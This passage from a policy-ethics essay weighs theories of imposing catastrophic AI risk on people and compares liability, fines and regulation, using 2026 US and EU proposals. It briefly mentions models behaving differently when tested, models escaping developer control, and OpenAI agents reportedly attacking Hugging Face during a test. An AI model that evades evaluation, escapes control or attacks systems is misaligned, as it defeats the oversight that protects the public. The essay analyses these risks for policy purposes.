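Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that exposing someone to risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they are all better off for being able to travel. Under this test, a large benefit to other people cannot make up for the lack of any benefit to the person exposed.

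Contractualists judge conduct by principles that free and equal people could agree on, as *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) puts it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches do not outweigh one death.

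Contractualists disagree about risk because they disagree about what each person is objecting to. Suppose a vaccine spares 10 million children a week of illness but kills one in 100,000 of them. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges such cases mainly by each person's prospects beforehand. Each child avoids a week of illness by accepting a tiny chance of death, which may be reasonable. Sophia Reibetanz argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know somebody will die, that person's objection should carry the full weight of a death. About 100 children will die from the vaccine, and no other child has as strong an objection to a week of illness.

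Judging risks by their outcomes seems too strict, since it would also forbid air travel if aeroplanes sometimes crash onto people below. Judging them by people's prospects can be too lenient, since it appears to allow a country to force a few people, chosen by lottery, into lethal medical experiments if everyone's chances before the draw are better with the research than without it.

### A useful model with a small chance of mass death

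A hypothetical model would be worth $200 to each of its billion users, but it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of helping somebody start a pandemic that kills a billion of the world's eight billion people at random. Each person's risk of death is then 1 in 800,000. At $10 million per statistical life, the figure Jones uses, that risk costs each person $12.50. The table shows what the different tests imply at these odds and if the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100.

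| Test | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs and benefits | Allows release: users gain $200 billion and the risk costs everyone $100 billion. | Forbids it: the risk costs $100 trillion. |
| Nozick's compensation | May allow it if the developer pays the seven billion non-users at least $87.5 billion and people do not live in fear. | Forbids it in practice: the developer would owe non-users at least $87.5 trillion. |
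| Hansson's fair practice | Forbids it unless non-users also benefit. | Forbids it, since even users lose overall. |
| Contractualism, by prospects | Probably allows it: a ban would cost each user $187.50, and release costs each non-user $12.50. | Forbids it: each person's risk costs $12,500. |
| Contractualism, by outcomes | Forbids it if a possible death counts in full. | Forbids it. |

Contractualists do not normally measure objections in money, so their rows are only a rough guide. They would also ask what else the developer could have done. If another month of testing would remove most of the risk and cost each user $5, non-users could reasonably reject any principle that let the developer skip that testing.

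Imposing the larger risk is wrong under every test, while imposing the smaller one is permissible under some but not others. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe covers AI development as a whole, not one model. If it is anywhere near right, the duty holds under all of these theories.

Contractualists who judge by outcomes have particular trouble with catastrophes. Suppose a drug gave everyone in the world a separate 1-in-800,000 chance of death. It would almost certainly kill about 10,000 people. The AI model gives each person the same chance of death, but there is a 99.999% chance that it will kill nobody. If these contractualists discount objections by the chance that anyone will have them, the AI model becomes far easier to justify than the drug. If they don't discount, they have to forbid anything that could conceivably kill someone. Judging by each person's prospects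 avoids both results, so it gives a better basis for a duty to prevent catastrophes, even though it seems more lenient.

Any limit on risk must also apply to all releases combined. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction in return for the benefits of AI, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 of them.

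### Risky surgery and consent

The third premise rules out profit as a justification, but a developer can also appeal to what AI might do for the people it endangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

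Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With x as the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

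These limits come from comparing immediate launch with never building superintelligence. Bostrom also considers waiting, and usually finds that a delay of a few years or less is best. By his figures, the average person has about a 12% chance of dying during a five-year wait. Waiting that long would therefore raise life expectancy if it cut the danger from 20% to 5%, but not if the danger fell only from 10% to 5%.

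But the people put at risk have different interests in when superintelligence is launched. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would give everyone, so she would lose almost nothing from a five-year delay, and almost any reduction in the danger would make it worthwhile for her. An 85-year-old man might not live to see the launch. A surgeon who thought an operation would benefit the average patient on a ward would still need each patient's consent to perform it.

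Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and does not claim to settle the whole question. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, doubts that the benefits justify the danger even for someone entirely selfish, because that person would probably be better off waiting at least a few years for people to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

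Häggström takes from Hansson a problem with asking everyone's permission. If each person has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, but if some people have no right to opt out, we can't call it informed consent. Häggström instead wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar request, a public statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe.

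American elections would give a decision more legitimacy than a company's board could, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population and cannot consent for everyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead from the human right to life, which people hold regardless of where they live or how their neighbours vote.

### Whether payment can make a risk permissible

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, from things with dignity, which have no equivalent. People have dignity, so nobody can make up for a death by supplying something of equal worth.

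A duty of safety still allows people to accept some risks for money. A window cleaner who asks for higher wages to work on tall buildings is accepting a small danger on terms he has chosen, not selling his life. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from many choices like his, so a government would misuse it by letting a company kill someone for $10 million.

In *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994), the political philosopher Robert Goodin compared permits to pollute with the medieval Church's sale of indulgences, which let sinners pay to reduce their punishment. He objected, among other things, that the sellers did not own what they sold and that the payment made a wrong seem all right. The first objection is especially strong for AI, because a government that sold a developer permission to risk a pandemic would be selling the right to endanger people all over the world,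 most of whom it does not govern.

Michael Sandel made a related argument in a 1997 newspaper article, *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*. He distinguished fines from fees much as Cooter distinguished sanctions from prices. He feared that letting rich countries buy the right to pollute would remove the stigma from polluting and weaken the sense that everyone should share the sacrifice, a worry close to crowding out.

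Economists often reply that if a harm is not priced, whoever causes it pays nothing, as with the factory smoke in Pigou's example. This is a good reply to someone who opposes a charge without proposing an alternative, but not to someone who wants to ban the activity, because a ban would stop the developer from releasing the model at all.

Goodin and Sandel object to selling permission, but charging a company for harm does not have to mean permitting the harm. A court can order a company to pay for the harm it caused and still declare that it acted wrongly. Someone who believes in a duty of safety can therefore support liability, as long as willingness to pay does not entitle a company to go ahead.

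### Apocalypse insurance

Under one argument from rights, developers would have to pay for permission to put people at risk. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, So8res (2023) argues that even people who want markets to settle almost everything should object to what AI companies are doing. So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, who later co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. In a reply to critics, he wrote that someone who risks other people's lives without being able to pay for them is committing "an indirect form of probabilistic theft".

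Nobody could claim on an insurance policy after human extinction, so developers would have to pay each person in advance for accepting the risk. More careful developers would pay less, and reckless ones could not afford to continue. Soares did not expect any country to adopt the scheme, but thought it was the right principle.

One commenter on the essay estimated what developers would have to pay for the risk they impose. The commenter took superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, and spread the payments over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. As the commenter pointed out, this leaves out the value of people's lives. At the American figure of $10 million a life, a 0.38% risk is worth $38,000 to each person, or about $300 trillion in total. Many people in poor countries would accept less than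 $38,000, but no developer could pay anything close to the total.

A developer might offer a share of its future wealth instead. In the same commenter's example, OpenAI plans to keep 10% of the universe if it succeeds, but agrees to keep 9% and give humanity the rest. This would cost the company nothing now and would not reduce the danger, even though the promised payment is enormous.

Some people might not accept the risk at any price. Another commenter would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Because the developer needs everyone's agreement, a single rich person could block the deal, which is Hansson's veto problem. A court could avoid this problem by setting the price itself, but people would then receive compensation for a risk they had not accepted, and Nozick's objection about who keeps the gains would apply.

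Not all libertarians would agree that AI risk violates anyone's rights. One commenter quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that people may use force only against an immediate and direct threat, because "vague and future" threats can be used to excuse tyranny. The commenter sees this as a fault in Rothbard's theory, since creating a serious risk of killing everybody plainly seems to wrong them.

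A commenter with experience of insurance law doubted that payment encourages responsibility at all. He described a furniture mover who destroyed a family's heirlooms and did not apologise, saying "there are insurances for that". The insurer paid almost nothing because the heirlooms had little market value.

The most useful alternative in the comments is based on self-defence rather than payment. Suppose a man is building a nuclear reactor at home for scientific research. He means no harm, but if a reasonable person would conclude that the reactor is likely to do serious damage, his neighbours are entitled to have him stopped, preferably by going to court. He can answer them by explaining his precautions and letting trusted inspectors in. Under this approach he has to show that the reactor is safe rather than say what he would pay to run it, so the approach still works when no payment would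 be acceptable. Häggström similarly thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, and argues that current tests cannot show this, partly because a capable model might behave differently when it is being tested.

### If a less careful rival will build it anyway

Many people at AI companies accept that they are endangering everyone and still think they should continue. According to Nolan, Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He also thinks the only good justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may otherwise build it.

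This defence depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer's system would have a 5% chance of killing everyone and a careless rival's would have a 20% chance. If the careful developer stays out, there is a 90% chance that the rival builds its system, so the total risk is 18%. If the careful developer builds too and the rival's plans do not change, the total rises to about 22%, because people now face danger from both. Building makes people safer only if it reduces the chance that the rival builds to below about 68%. If that chance falls to 50%, the total risk is 14.5%. But if competition also makes the rival rush, so that its system has a 30% chance of disaster, the total is about 19%, above the original 18%.

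So the developer needs to be safer than the rival and also have good evidence that its own work will stop the rival or make it more careful. Häggström's account of the industry's history suggests that such work often does neither. The founders of OpenAI did not trust DeepMind to build superintelligence, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI did not trust OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, and all of them are still building.

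The rival's intentions may also be uncertain. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between whether people are racing and whether racing is in their interests. She imagines cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their gates, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If the horses might contain soldiers, a city does not have to assume that its rivals will keep pulling no matter what it tells them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

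If building does improve everybody's prospects, the people at risk have reason to accept it. Some philosophers would still object. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a chemist named George who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic scientist will take it. Williams thought that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other scientist's, so we cannot decide whether he should take the job just by comparing the results. In the same way, the careful developer is answerable for its own 5% risk, and an engineer who refuses to work on the system wrongs nobody.

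The defence works only while the rival would continue, so a developer that relies on it has to support any workable agreement that would stop them both. Carlsmith accepts most of this. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to support a general halt and that a time may come when it should drop out alone, though he is not confident that it would.

Carlsmith also considers an argument for dropping out of the race now. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer should perhaps follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, which is to stop. He replies that some developers have made clear that they would continue whatever others did, so one company's restraint would not be part of a shared policy. This is a reason to think that stopping alone may achieve little, but it gives a developer no reason to build faster than it needs to.

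### Nobody left to compensate, and people not yet born

After human extinction, there would be no victims left to compensate and no court to order payment, so a duty to pay for harm would never take effect. A duty not to expose people to that danger applies before any harm occurs.

A company can fail in that duty even if nobody is hurt. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. He is uninjured, yet most people would say the player wronged him. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek explains this in *Imposing Risk* (2017) by arguing that a risk takes away some of a person's safe options, and so limits his freedom, whether or not it leads to injury.

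Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear bomb test, in 1945. Beforehand, physicists checked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it almost certainly would not, but wrote that the complexity of the argument made further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. That does not settle whether the scientists were entitled to go ahead, because they had to decide on the evidence they had at the time. Likewise, a developer cannot justify releasing an AI system by pointing out afterwards that everyone survived.

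A duty owed to particular people is harder to extend to future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The delay does not make this any less wrong, but the example assumes that the same child would have been born anyway. An AI system that changed the course of history would also change who met whom and which children they had. If it left people living under a permanent dictatorship, they could not say that it had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Some philosophers reply that you can wrong people by giving them a life in which others violate their rights, even if that life is worth living.

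If humanity went extinct, future people would never exist and so could have no complaint. Scanlon's contractualism considers only the interests of individuals, so it leaves no place for an objection from someone who is never born. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) examines whether such an extinction would be bad, and why. The answer depends partly on whether the absence of later generations is itself a loss, which is disputed, as mentioned earlier.

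People who think it is a loss if future lives never happen can still argue that we ought to prevent that loss, but they have to argue from the value of those lives, because a developer cannot owe a duty to people who never exist. Häggström sympathises with that argument but has come to regard it as an impractical detour, since he thinks AI may kill people who are alive today, and they already have a claim on developers.

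## What each view implies for regulation and institutions

A person's claim not to be put at risk protects her only if some institution can enforce it. People who think companies respond only to cost want institutions to make it expensive for companies to take dangerous risks. People who think safety is a duty want the law to forbid the worst risks, and people who think it is an aspiration want to encourage the companies that pursue it.

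| View | Institutions it recommends | When they work |
|---|---|---|
| Economic requirement | Liability, compulsory insurance, taxes, fines equal to the harm | Companies bear enough of the cost of danger to change what they do |
| Moral duty | Licences, bans, minimum standards, criminal penalties | Lawmakers can define the wrongful conduct and officials can detect it |
| Moral aspiration | Industry codes, company charters, public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers | Some people inside companies want to do more than they must, and outsiders notice when they do |

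Policy tools match the two views only loosely. In Cooter's terms, a fine equal to the harm is a price, while a much larger one can be a sanction. Whistleblower protection serves the economic requirement as well as the moral aspiration, because an employee who reveals a hidden flaw gives victims evidence for a lawsuit and inspectors a reason to visit.

A view about what motivates companies is therefore not enough to decide which institution to use. Two results from economics help with that choice, and both depend more on the kind of harm than on anyone's motives.

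### When to rely on lawsuits

The American economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, victims sue after an accident, while under regulation, officials set rules beforehand and check that companies follow them. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on four conditions.

1. Who knows more about the risk? Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works well when the company understands the danger better than officials do.
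2. Can the company pay? Damages it could never pay do not make it more careful.
3. Can the company escape suit? It may do so if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.
4. What does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with accidents that have happened, whereas regulators have to check harmless companies along with dangerous ones.

A chatbot might tell a man that his chest pain is indigestion, so he stays home and dies of a heart attack. Another model might help a terrorist make a virus that starts a pandemic. The four conditions lead to different conclusions for these cases.

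| Condition | Bad medical advice | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer knows more, since it can study real conversations and test thousands of variations. | The developer knows more about the model, but governments know more about biological weapons. |
| Ability to pay | A large developer can pay, and a small one can buy insurance. | No developer or insurer can pay. |
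| Escape from suit | The family has a written record, though it may struggle to prove that the advice caused the death. | Investigators may never learn who made the virus or which model helped. |
| Cost of running the system | Courts see only the answers that hurt somebody, while inspectors would have to check countless ordinary ones. | Inspectors have few companies to check, because few can train such a model. |

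Liability looks like the better main tool for medical advice, and people are already suing over similar harms. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, but this need not protect the company from liability. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

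Companies can also use contracts to avoid paying. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also stop developers from forcing victims into private arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. These clauses would make it harder for developers to avoid lawsuits, but they would not ensure that a developer had enough money to pay for the damage from a pandemic.

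For a pandemic, then, the second and third conditions make liability a poor main tool, even though the developer knows its own model better than regulators do. Regulators can narrow that gap by requiring developers to share their test results.

### When limits work better than charges

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of controlling a harmful activity. A government can charge for each unit of the activity or limit the number of units. If the government knew everything, the two would give the same result. Weitzman asked which does less damage when the government has misjudged what the activity is worth to the company doing it.

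Suppose a developer sells a biology model, without its usual safeguards, to approved laboratories. The government expects the 50th laboratory to bring the developer $50,000 in profit, and each one after that to bring $1,000 less than the one before. It could charge the developer $50,000 per laboratory or cap the number at 50. If demand is stronger and every laboratory brings $10,000 more than expected, the developer will supply 60 laboratories under the charge but still only 50 under the cap.

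If each laboratory adds $50,000 of expected harm, the right number is 60, because the ten laboratories excluded by the cap of 50 would bring more profit than harm. But the developer may be able to supervise only about 50 laboratories properly, so that each one beyond the 50th adds $4,000 more expected harm than the one before. The right number is then 52. The cap is slightly too strict, while the charge admits the eight laboratories that add the most harm.

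| | Loss from using the charge | Loss from using the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory adds the same harm | $0 | $50,000 |
| The harm from each further laboratory rises steeply | $160,000 | $10,000 |

In general, the expected advantage of the charge over the limit is

σ² × (c − d) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the government's error about profit, c is how fast the profit from one more unit falls, and d is how fast the harm from one more unit rises. In the example, σ is 10 and c is 1, in thousands of dollars. The charge is better by 50 when d is 0, and worse by 150 when d is 4. Limits are better whenever d is greater than c.

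This result depends on how quickly harm rises, not how large it is. A thousand more medical conversations probably produce about as many bad answers as the previous thousand, so a charge suits them. The risk of a pandemic depends mainly on the model's abilities, not its number of users. A model that explains textbook biology, or a slightly better one, adds little danger. But once a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a virus, the expected harm could jump. The government should therefore limit which abilities a developer may release and specify the safeguards required.

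Weitzman also found that uncertainty about the harm does not favour either tool unless it is linked to uncertainty about profit. Not knowing how dangerous AI is is therefore not enough reason to prefer a limit, because the government could set either tool wrongly.

His comparison is with a fixed charge, such as a tax. Damages for the actual harm rise as steeply as the harm does, so steeply rising harm would not count against liability if companies could always pay. But in Baker's example of a cyberattack, the company's bill stops rising at $400 billion while the harm continues to $5 trillion. Liability becomes a fixed charge above $400 billion, where a limit is most needed.

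*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a similar division, with one law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on a wider range of harms to consumers.

### Bessent's case for liability, and the waiver

The Trump administration has generally preferred liability for both kinds of harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent assumes that developers will be careful if they have to pay. "They can slow down any time they want to," he told CNBC, as Pringle reports. In the earlier example of two developers, one that slowed down alone would lose 25, so it would have reason to do so only if it expected to pay more than that in damages by continuing.

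Existing law may not make the threat of liability large enough. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. But an AI agent may break into a computer without anyone intending it to. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Victims could allege negligence instead. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that such claims could push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. But he doubts that courts will impose strict liability on the makers of AI they consider useful.

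Dickinson Wright is more confident about existing law, because courts tend to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer its website chatbot gave a customer. The next year, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. Both cases involve a chatbot that allegedly harmed the person using it, so they support Bessent's position on bad medical advice much more than his position on a pandemic.

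A lawsuit can also lead to limits on AI development. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If the court agreed, a judge would take on much of the role of a licensing agency without its specialist staff.

A few days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Bessent also accused the companies of seeking a liability exemption, telling Congress that this "is what they are asking for". But according to FedScoop, the essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. Such a waiver would address the risk that rivals break competition law by agreeing to slow down, but it would not stop a victim from suing for damages.

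Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI better, since the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm involving AI. If he meant that Amodei sought protection from lawsuits in his essay, he was wrong.

Lawmakers can grant the request for a waiver for safety talks and refuse the request to limit liability. The waiver could help both developers in the earlier example become careful together, at a cost of 5 each instead of 25. But competitors allowed to discuss safety could also discuss prices or how to keep others out, so the waiver would have to define the permitted subjects, and officials would need records of the meetings. Limiting liability would reduce the share of the harm that a developer bears, which is the opposite of what Bessent wants.

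### What the American bills assume about companies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

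The two sponsors defend the bill in different terms. Hawley makes an economic argument, saying it would give companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". Murphy calls hacking a crime and wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. Prison also partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, since an executive can serve a sentence even if the company has no money left. Because the bill covers dangers that a developer had reason to know about, a developer could not protect itself just by failing to test.

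But prosecutors would still have to prove what people knew. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts on a Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. A demanding standard of proof may rarely lead to a conviction, while a very loose one could punish people for accidents they could not have prevented.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, takes a different approach in her draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The draft would let a victim sue a developer if an AI system did something that would be unlawful for a person to do. The developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, so the victim would not have to prove what its managers knew or intended. This would close the gap that Weil identified. It would also give developers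 a reason to look for precautions that no rule requires, but only against harms for which they could afford to pay damages.

Republicans have proposed strict liability too. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would allow negligence and strict liability claims and add a duty of care for chatbots, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

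Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on the same day as Trahan's draft. According to the Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), it calls for independent audits before release and enforceable safety standards written by NIST, the federal standards agency. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, including loss of control over an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard. The framework would require developers to show that they have taken care before anyone gets hurt, whatever their motives. The incident reports could also give insurers some of the data they lack.

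In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing a similar duty, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test the products. This resembles the neighbours' demand that the man with the home-made reactor show it is safe. But the negotiators had apparently not settled what would count as reasonable, and a duty of care demands very little if developers only have to do what other developers do.

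It is harder to decide who may stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the order could cover development and internal use as well as release. This wider scope matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a release.

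Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes when the bill would let the government block a model's release or use. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term, and large enough to kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge.

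It is unclear whether this power would cover the delayed release described earlier, with its 2% chance of a $20 billion accident. The damage would be 20 times the threshold, but a judge might not regard a 2% chance as a near-term risk. If judges waited until disaster was likely, the bill would permit risks that people have a strong claim not to bear. A better threshold would include a probability as well as an amount of harm, with a lower probability for worse disasters.

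The draft also requires developers to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours. One would expect a company that wants to be careful but fears losing ground to propose such a bill, since it would bind its largest rivals too. Anthropic also had reason to want a judge involved. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

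State law already goes beyond voluntary promises. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Audit laws, such as those in California and Illinois, add outside review whether or not a model has hurt anyone. They make part of what was voluntary mandatory, though a company can easily pass an audit if the standard is weak. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The company said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the bill is consistent with that position only if it is strong itself.

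Other proposals rely almost entirely on duty. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. In Weitzman's terms, a ban is a limit of zero, which is right if even the first unit would do more harm than good. That may be true of a system nobody can control, but a ban on everything "advanced" would also stop models whose harms a court could price.

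### Fines and defective products in Europe

The European Union already backs safety duties with financial penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Regulators can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Axios reports that enforcement has begun, including for rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI, while the rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

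Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Tying the maximum to turnover stops the fine from becoming trivial as a company grows. But a large fine does not necessarily equal the harm, and being willing to pay it does not entitle a company to break the rules.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but will still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

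This could greatly help the family of the man with chest pain. But it would not make makers liable for all harm, because a maker can generally defend itself by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could cover some of the unexpected behaviour that worries AI researchers most. National legislatures also have to write the directive into their own law, so there is no record yet of how courts apply it to AI.

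### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Legal 500 expects the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, to begin with hearings and demands for documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours.

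The Democratic majority makes regulation more likely, but not certain. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework a much better chance of a vote. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Democrats would need 11 senators and about 30 representatives beyond their own members to reach that.

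The elections changed the prospects for state law more clearly. Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, so Congress is unlikely to accept the override in Anthropic's draft. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to replace only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and without him the bill could lose the Republican support it needs.

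Public concern seems to have helped. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than risks such as pandemics.

### Using a duty and a price together

The law can set a safety limit as a duty and enforce it with fines. This avoids much of the judgment-proof problem, because a fine only has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, not match the damage from the disaster the rule is meant to prevent. In Baker's example, the company would voluntarily spend $13.3 million on precautions, and society would want it to spend another $21.9 million. If inspectors always caught violations, a $25 million fine would be enough to make the company spend the extra amount, even though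 the cyberattack would do $5 trillion of damage.

Inspectors do not always catch violations, so the fine has to be larger than what the company saves by breaking the rule. If F is the fine and q is the chance the company has to pay it, breaking the rule is unprofitable only when q × F is greater than the saving. In the earlier example of a delayed release, skipping three months of required tests would save $300 million, so q × F would have to be more than $300 million.

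- At a maximum of $1 million per violation, the limit in California's 2025 law, one fine could never deter the company. The law would have to work through publicity instead.
- At the European maximum of $1.5 billion for a developer with a $50 billion turnover, the company would wait if it thought the chance of paying was above 20%.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, has fines of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A fine on that scale for all 90 days would come to $1.8 billion, so a chance of about 17% would be enough.

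These figures assume that regulators impose the maximum, which they may not.

Liability is still useful once the limit is in place. Suppose the tests reduce the chance of a $20 billion accident to 0.2%, leaving $40 million of expected harm, and an engineer then finds a $10 million precaution that would halve that harm. Regulators may not have heard of the precaution, but a developer that would have to pay for the accident has a reason to buy it. Shavell recommended using both regulation and liability for this reason. A rule suited to the average company is too weak for an unusually dangerous one, and liability gives that company a reason to do more. For liability to have this effect, lawmakers must not let compliance with the rules serve as a complete defence in court.

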